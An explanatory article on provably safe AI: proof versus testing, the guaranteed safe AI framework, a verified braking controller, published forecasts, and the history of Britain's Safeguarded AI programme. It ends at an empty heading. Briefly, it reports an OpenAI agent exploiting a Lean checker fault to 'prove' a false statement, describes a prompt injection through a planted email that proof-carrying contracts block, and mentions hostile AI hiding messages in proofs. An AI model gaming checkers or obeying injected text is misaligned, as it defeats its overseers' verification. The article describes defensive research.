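# Provably safe AI: how long it might take, and how unverified systems could be retired

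## What is provably safe AI?

Provably safe AI is AI that comes with a machine-checkable mathematical proof that it meets a formally stated safety requirement. The idea comes from formal verification, a branch of computer science in which engineers prove that a system meets a precise requirement in every case the requirement covers, including cases nobody tested. Formal verification took shape in the 1980s, and by 2000 chip designers and developers of critical software were routinely using automatic provers. One well-known product is seL4, the core of an operating system. Its developers put enormous effort into building it together with proofs of its properties.

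Two papers gave the idea its present form for AI. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) described an approach in which AI would write software along with proofs of its safety, and hardware would run only software with such proofs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defined a broader family of approaches, called guaranteed safe AI, which also accepts proven limits on the probability of harm where safety cannot be proved outright.

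### Proofs and tests

A test checks a system on one input, but a safety requirement covers every input. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) states the requirement for a program P: for every input x and every number of steps s, running P on x for s steps produces no violation. A thousand passed tests establish only a thousand instances of this statement, while a single violation refutes it. Exhaustive testing is possible in principle because a real computer has finitely many states. It is impractical because a machine with n bits of memory can have up to 2ⁿ states, and real machines have billions of bits.

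A proof covers all these cases without checking them one at a time. The usual method is to find an invariant, a property that holds in every starting state, that every step of the program preserves, and that rules out a violation. An engineer can prove each part from the code by reasoning about a single state or step. Induction then extends the result to runs of any length.

Alan Turing's 1936 result implies that no single procedure can sort all programs into safe and unsafe ones. This does not stop engineers from proving a particular program safe, but they have no assurance that the search for a proof will end. For this reason, Kang and Kim advise designing a system around its safety proof from the start instead of building it first and looking for a proof later.

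Finding a formal proof is hard because a proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with length. With an alphabet of two symbols, there are about a trillion strings of length 40. Two separate proofs of length 20 have only about two million candidates in total, so human and artificial provers try to break a problem into parts. Checking a proof is far easier because a program can go through it line by line and confirm that each step follows a permitted rule. Tegmark and Omohundro cite Metamath, a system for writing formal proofs, whose checker is 300 lines of Python and takes time proportional to the length of the proof.

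This imbalance makes the scheme conceivable for AI. An untrusted system can search for a proof and hand over a proof certificate, a record that others can check without trusting whoever produced it. People then need to understand the requirement and the checker, but not the proof. But the checker has to be correct, and it is software that can have faults of its own. Kang and Kim report that two releases in 2026 of Lean, a widely used proof language, fixed four faults that could have let false proofs through. OpenAI's models had helped to find them, and an OpenAI agent used one of the faults to produce two different "proofs" of a false statement.

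### The guaranteed safe AI framework

Dalrymple and colleagues build every guarantee from three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks that the system meets the specification, given the world model, and supplies evidence that outsiders can audit.

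The world model is needed because harm comes from the effects an AI system's outputs have in the world. Without one, a verifier can prove facts about the outputs, such as that a number stays below a limit, but not about their effects. The model need not be complete or exact. It can allow for a range of possible behaviour, for instance by people, and the specification must then hold across the whole range.

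The strongest form of evidence is a proof that the system always meets the specification. A verifier might instead establish an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that bound that converges on the true value as computing time increases. Martinez Suñe, replying to a critic online, stressed that the approach does not require a failure rate of zero. The paper ranks verifiers from V0 to V10.

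| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| V0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| V1 | Ad hoc tests |
| V2 | A standard set of tests, comparable across systems |
| V3 | Test templates with randomly varied content, plus automated evaluations |
| V4 | Black-box fuzzing: a tool invents new test inputs in response to the system's outputs |
| V5 | White-box fuzzing: the tool also uses the system's internal states |
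| V6 | Sampling that would cover every possible input if it ran forever |
| V7 | The same eventual coverage, with a search that starts where failures seem likeliest |
| V8 | The same, with a known figure for how much remains uncovered after a finite time |
| V9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which is zero in the case of a formal proof |
| V10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

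Only V8, V9 and V10 count as strong guarantees. Provably safe AI in the strict sense begins at V9. V10 adds little to V9 because a short checking program can replace a human reader.

The paper has similar scales for the other two components. The scale for world models starts with no model, then moves through black-box simulators trained on data and models proved consistent with the laws of physics. At the top, no model is needed because the specification holds in every possible world. The scale for specifications runs from none to a complete encoding of everything people might want. Even a strong verifier guarantees little if the world model is poor. Suppose the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, and the verifier has proved a system safe for n steps. The real system is then safe throughout with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001 and n is 1,000, this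 lower bound is about 37%.

### A worked example: stopping in time

A car approaching an obstacle is a small example that shows all three components. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian, 2022) splits the driving task between a main controller and a small safety controller. The main controller requests an acceleration, and it can be any algorithm, including a machine-learned one. The safety controller, which is the only part that needs a proof, either passes the request on or replaces it with full braking.

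Their world model is school physics. The car's position changes at a rate equal to its speed v, and its speed changes at a rate equal to its acceleration. The car does not reverse. The main controller never requests an acceleration above A, full braking slows the car at a rate B, and at most T seconds pass between one decision and the next. The specification is that the car's speed is zero if the car is at or beyond the obstacle's position.

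The safety controller lets a request through only if the gap to the obstacle is at least

vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B).

The first two terms give the distance the car covers in the next interval if it accelerates as hard as it can. The last term gives the distance it then needs to stop.

In a sample run, Selvaraj and colleagues put the stopping point at 28 metres and full braking at 5 m/s². Suppose the car starts 28 metres from that point at 15 m/s (54 km/h), can accelerate at 2 m/s², and has a safety controller that decides every tenth of a second. The formula gives 24.61 metres, which is less than the gap, so the request goes through. If the car accelerates fully, a tenth of a second later it is moving at 15.2 m/s with 26.49 metres left. The formula now gives 25.25 metres, so the request goes through again. After another tenth of a second, the speed is 15.4 m/s and the gap is 24.96 metres,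 but the formula gives 25.89 metres. The safety controller therefore brakes, and the car stops after another 23.72 metres, 1.24 metres before the stopping point.

So far this is a test of one case. The proof uses the invariant that the gap is always at least v²/(2B), the distance the car needs to stop from its current speed. The car must start with at least this gap. While a request is in force, the formula already allows enough room for the worst that can happen before the next decision. While the car brakes, the gap and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount. If the gap reaches zero, v²/(2B) must also be zero, so the car is standing still. Selvaraj and colleagues checked this argument by machine in KeYmaera X, a proof tool for systems that combine software with physical motion. The proof holds for all positive values of A, B and T, and for any main controller that keeps within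 its limits.

The proof guarantees nothing when real conditions differ from the model. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s² of braking, the car in the example hits the obstacle at about 6 m/s, or 22 km/h. The model also excludes obstacles that appear within the stopping distance, because no controller could stop in time, so the guarantee does not cover a child who runs out between parked cars. The model assumes that the measured speed and distance are correct. The specification also does not cover the driver behind, who may not expect full braking.

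A subtler problem appeared when Selvaraj and colleagues tried a less cautious formula based on the acceleration actually requested. It approved some unsafe requests when the car would stop partway through an interval. The faulty version could still be proved safe using a world model that covered only the end of each full interval.

Kang and Kim sort such gaps into four conditions that any safety proof depends on but cannot itself establish. The checker must accept only valid proofs, the underlying mathematical theory must be free of contradiction, the definitions must capture what people mean by safety, and the model must match the deployed system. In the wet road example, the last condition fails. Engineers use the term "validation" for checking whether a specification meets people's needs. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities from a conference of more than 100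 participants, distinguishes whether one built the right system from whether one built the system right.

One remedy is to monitor the assumptions while the system runs. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitors that detect signs that the world model is wrong and switch to a simple backup, because just turning off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) combines an invariant proof of this kind with monitoring in Autoware, a driving software package. The method also extends to learned controllers. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) covers a car controlled by a neural network, and the slowest of the eight proofs it lists took 105 seconds of computer time.

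### The three-step path of 2023

A car braking in a straight line needs a page of mathematics. Tegmark and Omohundro want the same kind of assurance for the most capable AI systems, and regard it as the only route to controlling them. Their path has three steps:

1. AI discovers the algorithms and knowledge needed for a task.
2. AI implements them as proof-carrying code, which is software delivered with a proof that running it satisfies a stated specification.
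3. Industry adopts a global standard for provably compliant hardware and operating systems, which run only code that carries such a proof, with stricter specifications where the risk is greater.

The computer scientist George Necula introduced proof-carrying code in the late 1990s so that a computer could safely run programs from untrusted sources. Its early uses were modest, such as showing that a program handles its data types correctly. Tegmark and Omohundro expect machine learning to extend the method to much larger claims by finding proofs far too complex for people to write. Humans would keep control of the specification, and AI would help them notice what they had left out.

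The second step contains the most contentious part of the plan. Tegmark and Omohundro do not expect the deployed code to be a neural network, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. They argue that neural networks are powerful because they learn easily, and that once a network has found a good algorithm, ordinary software can run it just as well. AI would therefore either write that software directly or extract it from a trained network through mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their answers. Whether anyone can do this for a large language model without losing much of its ability is an empirical question. The 2023 paper gives reasons to hope so but does not demonstrate it. The 2024 framework leaves open whether the deployed system is a neural network, because its guarantee can rest on checking each output of a system whose inner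 workings nobody understands.

### Three levels of ambition

Work under the heading of provable safety differs enormously in scale, and it helps to separate three levels.

In the most modest kind of provably safe AI, the proof covers the ordinary software and hardware between an AI and the world, and the AI itself can be anything. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) proved that the software layer of a small AI agent framework keeps a stated policy whatever action the AI outputs. Their guarantee assumes that every effect passes through that layer, and it doesn't cover whether what the AI writes is true.

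Verified actions in a bounded domain go further, because the proof covers the effects of each action, using a world model of that limited setting. The braking controller is one example. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes another, in which an AI agent must attach a proof to every action it requests. In the paper's example, a travel agent's AI may commit at most 2,000 euros, book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and send a passport only to the consulate. If a planted email tells the AI to send the passport elsewhere, the request fails because no valid proof exists that it respects the contract. The scheme doesn't verify the agent itself, but the parties must trust the proof checker, the description of what each tool does, and the software that controls the agent's access. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes a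 related design with compact certificates, so the checker doesn't have to repeat the agent's whole computation.

The most ambitious aim is a verified general AI, a system that can do most intellectual work and has a proof covering its behavior wherever people use it. Tegmark and Omohundro mean this kind of system when they write about an AI that provably never lies, escapes or invents a bioweapon. Such a proof would require a specification of harm in open-ended situations and a world model that includes human beings.

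An estimate of how long provable safety will take means little unless the forecaster names the level. A forecast of "within five years" is already right for some of the software around an AI, but could be wrong by decades for a general AI. Dalrymple and colleagues expect quick partial successes, such as secure computer access and verified sensors, to be feasible even if the most ambitious proposals are not. The level also determines how much a success is worth, and a short forecast for a narrow domain leaves that open. When *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* appeared online, one commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work would remain if people used AI only for tasks they could formally verify.

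### Certified and unverified systems

A proof affects which systems people may run only if a rule requires it and someone has the authority to apply that rule. A certified system is an AI system for which an authorised body has accepted the evidence that it meets a required specification. An unverified system is one without the proof certificate that a given rule would require. Both terms depend on the rule, so the same chatbot could be certified under a requirement about network access and unverified under one about harmful advice. A system can be safe without being verified, and a car with a certified braking controller may still hit something on a wet road.

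A phase-out removes products that do not meet a new requirement from use on a schedule. How much it removes depends on how ambitious the requirement is. If the rule requires only verified software around an AI, operators could keep their models and replace the surrounding software. Operators would have to retire the models themselves, including nearly every large language model now in service, if the rule requires a verified general AI of the kind Tegmark and Omohundro describe.

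## How long do researchers expect it to take?

Few researchers have published an estimate of how long provable safety will take. Most who have are supporters of the idea, and they seldom give both a date and a result that someone could check on that date. The estimates also cover different milestones. One forecaster may be predicting when AI will find proofs as well as a mathematician does, and another may be predicting when the world's computers will run verified software.

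### "Soon", in 2023

In September 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that their whole plan, including a general AI with proofs of its safety, would "soon be technically feasible", but they gave no year. They based this mainly on how quickly automated theorem proving was improving. In 2020, OpenAI's language model GPT-f proved 56.5% of the theorems in Metamath. Two years later, Meta's HyperTree Proof Search proved 82.6%.

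Tegmark and Omohundro expected automated theorem proving to keep improving for two reasons. Machine learning had already transformed chess and Go, which are similar search problems. AI could also generate its own training material, partly by translating informal mathematics into formal language, a process called autoformalization. They compared theorem proving in 2023 with several other fields of AI around 2014, just before machine learning overtook older methods in those fields.

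These figures measure only a small part of what the forecast covers. The same paper divides the production of proof-carrying code into four tasks: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. People had already formalized and proved Metamath's theorems, so a score on them mostly reflects skill at the last task. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro considered writing the code and proving it correct to be the really hard tasks. If writing the specification is the hard part instead, the trend in theorem proving is weak evidence for the forecast of "soon".

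Tegmark and Omohundro also raised a timing problem. Their plan requires someone to turn what a neural network has learned into ordinary code. An AI might do this by explaining its own knowledge, as a physicist can write equations for the motion of a ball that most people only know how to catch. But humans are the only species that does this fairly well, so an AI may need general intelligence first, and some researchers think that would be too late. Alternatively, a second AI could study the first one's network using mechanistic interpretability. Tegmark and Omohundro were impressed by that field's progress but noted how few people worked in it.

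In an undated online comment, Omohundro again expected that AI would "soon" produce systems with verified safety proofs quickly and cheaply. He added that people can already do this, but the work is laborious and they usually attempt it only when the stakes are high.

### The forecasts of July 2024

Omohundro and Ben Goldhaber, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, gave more definite dates in *Provably Safe AI* (2024). They reported that many researchers in the field expected AI to prove theorems at the level of human PhDs in about two years, or by the middle of 2026. They did not name the researchers or say how to measure that level.

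They also gave an example from software. A team in 2024 might spend a year designing, building and testing a system that used AI to control an industrial process safely. Two years later, they wrote, an AI tool might take a specification of the requirements and generate a formally verified version in an afternoon. That does not include the time needed to write the specification.

The boldest dates appear in what they called a potential positive scenario. In 2025, groups would adapt Llama 4, an open-weight model that Meta had not yet released, to generate verified software and hardware. Organisations would give it their existing code and documentation and receive provably secure replacements. The world's software vulnerabilities would rapidly disappear. Chipmakers would use the same AI to design secure chips. Governments would sign treaties enforced by hardware, and GPUs, the processors that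 run most large AI models, would execute only constrained models.

Goldhaber and Omohundro attached no probability to this scenario, so it would be unfair to score it as a prediction, but it shows how quickly they thought events could move. Elsewhere in the post they were more cautious about hardware. They described replacing it as a much larger project than replacing software, and gave no date.

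Goldhaber and Omohundro's urgency came from forecasts about AI in general. They cited Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who thought human-level AI was likely by 2027 and superhuman AI was likely in 2028 or 2029. Such fast progress would leave less time for safety work, but it would also produce AI that could do much of that work. They therefore advised against large efforts to build systems with 2024 tools and recommended preparing material that stronger tools would need, such as libraries of specifications and formal models of mechanical and electrical engineering.

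### A lower bound of five to ten years

One reader of the post replied that the programme would need at least "a 5-10-year Manhattan project", even with powerful AI to help. Even an effort that began in 2024 would therefore finish between 2029 and 2034 at the earliest. The reader concluded that most of the programme would come too late if Aschenbrenner was right, but gave no calculation for the estimate.

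Omohundro answered that if AI advanced as fast as Aschenbrenner predicted, AI would do most of the work, provided people knew what they wanted from it. The reader accepted this but said the main bottleneck would be getting programmers to change how they worked and owners to upgrade large parts of the world's infrastructure, much of it physical. Omohundro agreed that the human response was the great unknown, and suspected that big changes would not come until AI had caused disasters. But he said programmers would not need to learn formal verification, because they could ask AI to do it. He also pointed to how fast Microsoft, Meta and Google were building data centres. By the end of the exchange, they disagreed about how fast people would put proofs to use, but hardly at all about how fast AI would learn to write them.

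Another critic, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had declined an invitation to co-author the guaranteed safe AI paper, proposed bets of up to $10,000 that certain projects on Goldhaber and Omohundro's list would not succeed by the end of 2026. These included a provably unpickable mechanical lock and a library that would formally specify all the popular machine-learning methods, with provable bounds on their behaviour. He expected the library to provide no useful bounds, because GPUs do not always produce identical results from identical inputs and AI developers use several formats for rounding numbers.

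Omohundro replied that a proof can use an interval certain to contain the result, rather than predict the result exactly. Another participant objected that in a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, the intervals would grow until they excluded nothing. A small example from Omohundro shows how this happens. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but a simple method that ignores the link between the two x's takes the worst case for each and returns an interval from −1 to 1. Cleverer methods keep track of such links, but tracking all of them takes time that grows exponentially. Omohundro then conceded that trying to bound the behaviour of large neural networks might not be fruitful, and returned to the 2023 plan, in which the AI writes a simpler program instead.

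### The estimates side by side

The remaining estimates are vaguer. Atlas Computing's *The Opportunity for AI and Formal Verification*, a strategy document from an organisation that promotes the idea, suggests that AI could make formal verification widespread "in years not decades". The document is undated, so it is unclear when that period starts. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda published in July 2026, ranks the formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. It says AI coding agents could make verification practical at scale but does not say when.

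| Forecaster and date | What they expected | What it covers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark and Omohundro, September 2023 | Feasible "soon" | Everything up to a verified general AI | No deadline; theorem proving has advanced as they hoped |
| Goldhaber and Omohundro, July 2024, reporting other researchers | PhD-level theorem proving in about two years | Finding proofs | Correct |
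| Goldhaber and Omohundro, July 2024 | A verified industrial control system in an afternoon, possibly within two years | Writing and proving code from a given specification | Partly borne out |
| Goldhaber and Omohundro, July 2024, as a scenario | Rapid replacement of flawed software from 2025 | Ordinary software everywhere | Has not happened |
| Goldhaber and Omohundro, July 2024 | "A much larger project" than software | Replacement of hardware | No date to score |
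| A reader of their post, 2024 | At least 5 to 10 years of a "Manhattan project" | The whole programme, including physical infrastructure | Not yet due |
| Hatfield-Dodds, 2024 | No library with useful bounds for machine learning by the end of 2026 | Proofs about machine-learning methods | Due at the end of the month |
| Atlas Computing, undated | "Years not decades" | Widespread verification of critical infrastructure | Too vague to score |

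Each row rests on the judgement of a few people, most of whom wanted the research to go ahead. Larger panels are possible. *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020) put 30 questions about the field's past, present and future to 130 specialists, but it came before most of the AI progress that the later forecasts depend on.

### What has come due

The forecast about theorem proving was right, though a little cautious. By late 2026, AI was proving research-level theorems and writing the proofs so that a computer could check them.

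The same skill has carried over to software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with the verification company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude worked on the compiled code, the instructions that the machine runs, so the proofs do not depend on the compiler, which translates programmers' code into those instructions. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*, 2026), or almost 1.5 million per library, far more than anyone could read.

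The forecast of an afternoon's work is harder to judge. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reports that one person with a fleet of AI agents and ordinary consumer subscriptions built a complete computing stack in five weeks. The stack ran from an application down to a chip design ready for manufacture, and each layer had a stated grade of verification. Earlier verified systems, such as seL4 and the CompCert compiler, took expert teams years. The five-week project was much bigger than a control program for one industrial process, so it neither confirms nor refutes the afternoon forecast. But it supports the broader expectation that AI would cut years of verification work to weeks or less.

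Engineers have long treated proofs as an extra expense on top of writing the software. *AI with Authority* argues that this reverses once AI writes code faster than people can review it, because using so much code is then practical only with an automatic checker. If that holds generally, companies would have a commercial reason to adopt verification without waiting for a law.

However, flawed software has not been replaced. In October 2026, well over a year after the scenario was supposed to begin, Anthropic still described most software as riddled with bugs, which AI could now easily find and exploit. Its 123 libraries are a real advance, but Claude proved particular security properties of existing code, whereas the scenario had AI rewriting whole systems and proving the new versions correct. Proving existing code is easier for users, who can keep running what they have wherever the proof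 succeeds. If the attempt uncovers a bug, someone must still fix it and everyone affected must install the fix.

Companies that use formal verification tend to reserve it for their most critical components. *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* (Parno, 2026) describes how Amazon uses Verus, a tool that checks programs written in Rust against a mathematical specification. Its uses include key parts of the Nitro Isolation Engine, a component of Amazon's cloud service. *Formal Verification Has Become Essential*, an essay by the formal methods company Galois, calls verified systems "still rare, expensive, and mostly isolated from one another", although it also says that AI makes proof abundant. The proofs often use different languages and tools, so engineers cannot simply join two verified components into one verified system.

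Even verified software for running AI models is at an early stage. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (November 2026) introduces Keystone, a new project funded by Britain's Safeguarded AI programme. Keystone aims to build software that serves language models to users, with machine-checked guarantees of correctness. Many customers' queries can share one GPU, and a fault in this software could break the separation between them or let an attacker shut the service down. Keystone belongs to the most modest level of provable safety. Under the 2024 scenario, such software would have been in wide use by the time the team had only recently begun this work.

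### Four different forecasts

Researchers have so far done well at producing proofs but poorly at getting them widely used, and there are reasons to expect this to continue. Provable safety requires finding proofs, writing specifications, modelling the physical world and persuading people to adopt the result. Progress on one of these is weak evidence of progress on the others.

AI is unusually well suited to finding proofs, because it can make a huge number of attempts and keep whichever one a proof checker accepts. The checker's results can also be used as training data. More computing power therefore tends to produce more proofs, and forecasters can extrapolate from past success rates with some confidence.

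Specifications have no such checker, since only people can tell whether a specification captures what they wanted. How long it takes to write one depends on the subject. Tegmark and Omohundro thought it quite easy to specify that nobody may access a computer without valid credentials, and proposed starting with problems like that before attempting requirements such as "don't drive humanity extinct". Keystone's subject is also relatively easy to specify, because a language model's next word is a well-defined mathematical function of its parameters and the preceding text. The project's description calls this unusual for a large software system.

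Hatfield-Dodds asked what specification for a biology laboratory could block dangerous outcomes without blocking valuable research. A commenter with experience in cryptography recalled that cryptographers had needed decades to define concepts much simpler than the attacks on society that Omohundro wanted to rule out. Omohundro replied that work could begin with narrower rules, such as requiring proof that a voting system carries out the agreed procedure. This is more achievable, but the commenter pointed out that it would not stop an AI from helping someone build a bioweapon.

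Mike Dodds of Galois opens his June 2025 essay *Specifications Don't Exist* by separating things that are difficult from things that are merely expensive. Proofs of ordinary software were mostly expensive, and AI has made them cheaper. But cheaper labour does not solve the problem if nobody can say what a system should do.

Hardware shows why physical modelling needs a separate forecast. Computer scientists have verified digital circuits since the 1980s, and chipmakers have a strong incentive to support the work because chips are hard to correct after they are sold. But a logically perfect circuit can still fail physically. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads one row of a memory chip so often that bits flip in the neighbouring rows. Omohundro thinks a full solution will probably need a model of the chip's electromagnetic and material properties. Modelling is harder when an adversary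 can interfere with the materials. For example, a structural engineer's calculation assumes that a steel beam has its stated strength, and someone who tampers with the beam's manufacture makes the calculation wrong without changing the proof. Researchers need measurements and experiments to test such models, and these take time however quickly AI can search for proofs. The five-week chip design shows how fast the digital work can now be, but provably compliant hardware also has to withstand physical attack.

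Adoption depends least on how quickly proofs can be produced. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, an essay about the threat of AI-enabled cybercrime, lists several reasons why industries defend themselves slowly, and free proofs would remove none of them. Makers of medical devices must follow the US Food and Drug Administration's rules on software updates. Other companies fear lawsuits, or need their products to keep working with older equipment and with devices from vendors who have no incentive to cooperate. Some cannot tolerate an interruption, so in the short term they would rather let attackers keep exploiting a flaw than stop the system to fix it.

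Competition also affects the timeline. One participant in the 2024 discussion thought it nearly certain that a rule requiring proofs for every potentially dangerous use of AI would leave those who obeyed it far behind their rivals, even after a massive effort to improve verification. Omohundro held that an AI which cannot supply a proof "has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting". That is a judgement about how much performance society should give up for safety, and it affects when verified systems will come into general use as much as any technical result does.

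If each of the four parts has a 70% chance of being ready by a certain year, and the chances are independent, the chance that all four will be ready is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. The chances are probably not independent, because better AI would help with several parts at once, but the combined chance could not exceed 70% even if all four parts always succeeded or failed together. A project at the modest level, such as verified software around an AI, often doesn't need a model of the physical world. It would then need only three parts, and the chance that all three will be ready would be about 34%, again assuming independence.

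## How did Britain's public programme fare against its plan?

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million British research programme, began in April 2024 with a plan that ranged from finding proofs to persuading people to use the result. Its funder is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that backs research it considers unlikely to happen otherwise. At the launch, ARIA compared the guarantees it wanted with safety standards in nuclear power and passenger aviation, The Next Web reported in *'British DARPA' to build AI gatekeepers for 'quantitative safety guarantees'* (2024). By December 2026, ARIA had cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme and turned the applications part towards cybersecurity, and the first director had stepped aside.

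### The plan of 2024

David Dalrymple, the first director, is also the lead author of the guaranteed safe AI paper. The programme's founding thesis, Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), describes a way to get useful work out of an AI that nobody trusts. He explained it further in the Future of Life Institute's *David Dalrymple on Safeguarded, Transformative AI*, a podcast interview from about January 2025. For an electricity grid, it would work roughly as follows:

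1. Engineers and AI assistants write a world model of the grid and a safety specification, and people audit both.
2. A powerful AI in a sealed computing environment designs a controller for the grid and searches for a proof that it meets the specification.
3. A proof checker inside the sealed environment tests the proof. If it passes, only the controller comes out, because a hostile AI could hide messages in the proof.
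4. While the controller runs, a "gatekeeper" checks each action in advance. If an action carries too high a risk of putting the grid in a state from which it could not recover, a simpler backup controller takes over.

The last step has the same structure as the braking controller described earlier, but it guarantees that the chance of an unsafe outcome stays below a fixed limit for every plausible set of starting conditions. In one sample specification, Dalrymple set a limit of one in 10,000 on the chance that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

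He divided the work into three technical areas and gave each an objection to disprove.

| Area | Objection | Planned demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | Software with which experts who are not mathematicians can build models and specifications, plus a proof checker |
| Machine learning | Training an AI that provably meets a specification would not be competitive | A learned controller, tested in simulation, that has proven safety bounds and outperforms uncertified ones |
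| Applications | Nobody would use such an AI, because the market would choose ordinary AI | An organisation running such a system in its everyday operations |

Dalrymple wanted the programme, by its end, to beat existing methods on both performance and robustness in at least one narrow field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. His candidates included grid balancing, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile phone networks. He put the cost of balancing the electricity grid at about £3 billion a year, up from roughly half a billion ten years earlier. In the podcast he expected a demonstration in a few fields "probably sometime around 2028". At the time about 57 mathematicians were working on the theory, and he called the whole scheme "mostly theoretical".

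Dalrymple also hoped the demonstration would convince governments and companies that they could reasonably hold back from unrestricted superhuman AI while researchers developed a safe alternative. In his simplified model, their choice depends on how many years the research takes and how much of unrestricted AI's economic value the safe systems capture in the meantime. In his revised thesis, from later in 2024, Dalrymple put current perceptions at 30 years and 3% of the value, which gives no one a reason to hold back. A successful programme would shift perceptions to 13 years and 6%, making it rational for each player to hold back as long as the others do too. He put the actual figures after a successful programme at 10 years and 20%. All these numbers are illustrative and do not come from a survey or a schedule of work.

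### On schedule until mid-2025

The thesis gave few dates for the funding calls, but it put theory first, followed by early work with prospective users, whom Dalrymple had originally left until last. ARIA kept roughly to this order. The theory call closed in May 2024, and ARIA promised applicants an answer by 10 July. Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice, *Safeguarded AI*, listed up to £3.5 million for the first year and 10 to 16 expected awards. A call for teams to build the software tools followed in February 2025, for which Innovate UK Business Connect listed £14.2 million. In April, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams across the country were working on applications.

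The machine-learning area was the largest single commitment. ARIA first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. It then planned to give one non-profit organisation £18 million, almost a third of the programme's budget. DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) listed that competition in June 2025.

### ARIA stops the machine-learning phase

ARIA never made the award. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from 28 November, Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he had expected. He now thought general models would soon have many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to develop anyway. A dedicated team therefore seemed much less valuable, and he expected ARIA would probably select none of the applicants. When he mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer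 shortly before applications closed, the officer asked why they did not stop the competition immediately. Dalrymple had not realised they could. He quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

How well that forecast has held up depends on the task. Under the revised thesis, the machine-learning team had four tasks: translating expert knowledge into formal models, reasoning consistently about those models, verifying that an action or plan is safe, and training controllers that can pass verification. General models have since become very good at finding proofs without ARIA's money, as Claude's work on 123 software libraries shows. For software, that covers much of the third task. It is weak evidence on the fourth, because proving facts about existing code is different from training a neural network to run a power grid within proven limits. The cancellation left the planned controller without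 the team that was supposed to build it.

### What happened to the applications

The applications area changed a few months later, for a different reason. ARIA explains on its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, that it had wanted to demonstrate a way of using powerful AI that was much less risky than general chat access. The plan assumed that developers might keep the most dangerous models from the public, and ARIA concluded that rapid progress had disproved this. It dropped the planned second phase of physical applications, such as energy networks, and moved the area's main focus to cybersecurity. Existing first-phase projects could run to their scheduled end, and ARIA considered extending a few that had made exceptional progress. ARIA now describes the original machine-learning area as "cancelled" and the original applications area as "repurposed".

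Dalrymple also decided to give up the directorship and become the programme's technical adviser. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, succeeded him. ARIA said at the time that contracts for the tools would not change and that the first applications would probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. In mid-October 2026 ARIA still listed Ammann as director, but by late November its team list included no director and no explanation why.

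### The second thesis

Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) replaced the original thesis and moved the £18 million to the tools. It also dropped one of the original aims in favour of helping society withstand attacks and accidents, because Ammann judged that a timely international agreement to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers had become less likely.

The new tools are for large numbers of AI agents working in parallel under human supervision. One is a common mathematical language that can combine, for example, the differential equations of a physical process with the discrete steps of a program. Another is a database that accepts a theorem only if a proof checker has passed it. A third helps people inspect specifications, which still need human judgement, by showing them edge cases and hidden assumptions. The programme is due to end in late 2027. She defined success by then as "credible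 proof points" on consequential systems, along with the tools that made them possible.

Dalrymple had already suggested the first one, a formally verified firewall, in November 2025. A firewall is software that controls which data may pass between networks. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once had dedicated wires between their sites but now often send data over the internet, where attackers can reach it. A decade earlier, the HACMS programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, had shown that verified software could resist expert attackers. Dalrymple thought AI could make such software faster and cheaper to produce. He preferred information technology because it produces results sooner, and he now expected AI to change society earlier than he had previously thought.

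The firewall was a "leading hypothesis", and ARIA did not require it. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for cybersecurity proposals, lists the network perimeters of critical infrastructure as one kind of target, alongside the software that runs AI models and the proof checkers. Teams work in eight-week sprints. They spend six weeks building and verifying a component, then an independent "red team" spends a week trying to break it. In the last week, everyone reviews the results and picks the next target.

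Microelectronics matters because correct source code can still become vulnerable when a compiler translates it or a flawed chip runs it. ARIA therefore wants proofs to extend from the code down to the hardware. But often the only description of how a chip's instructions behave is hundreds of pages of ambiguous prose, which someone must first turn into mathematics. Proofs also do not prevent many kinds of attack. ARIA estimates that attacks that do not rely on deceiving people or compromising suppliers account for only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

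### Results by December 2026

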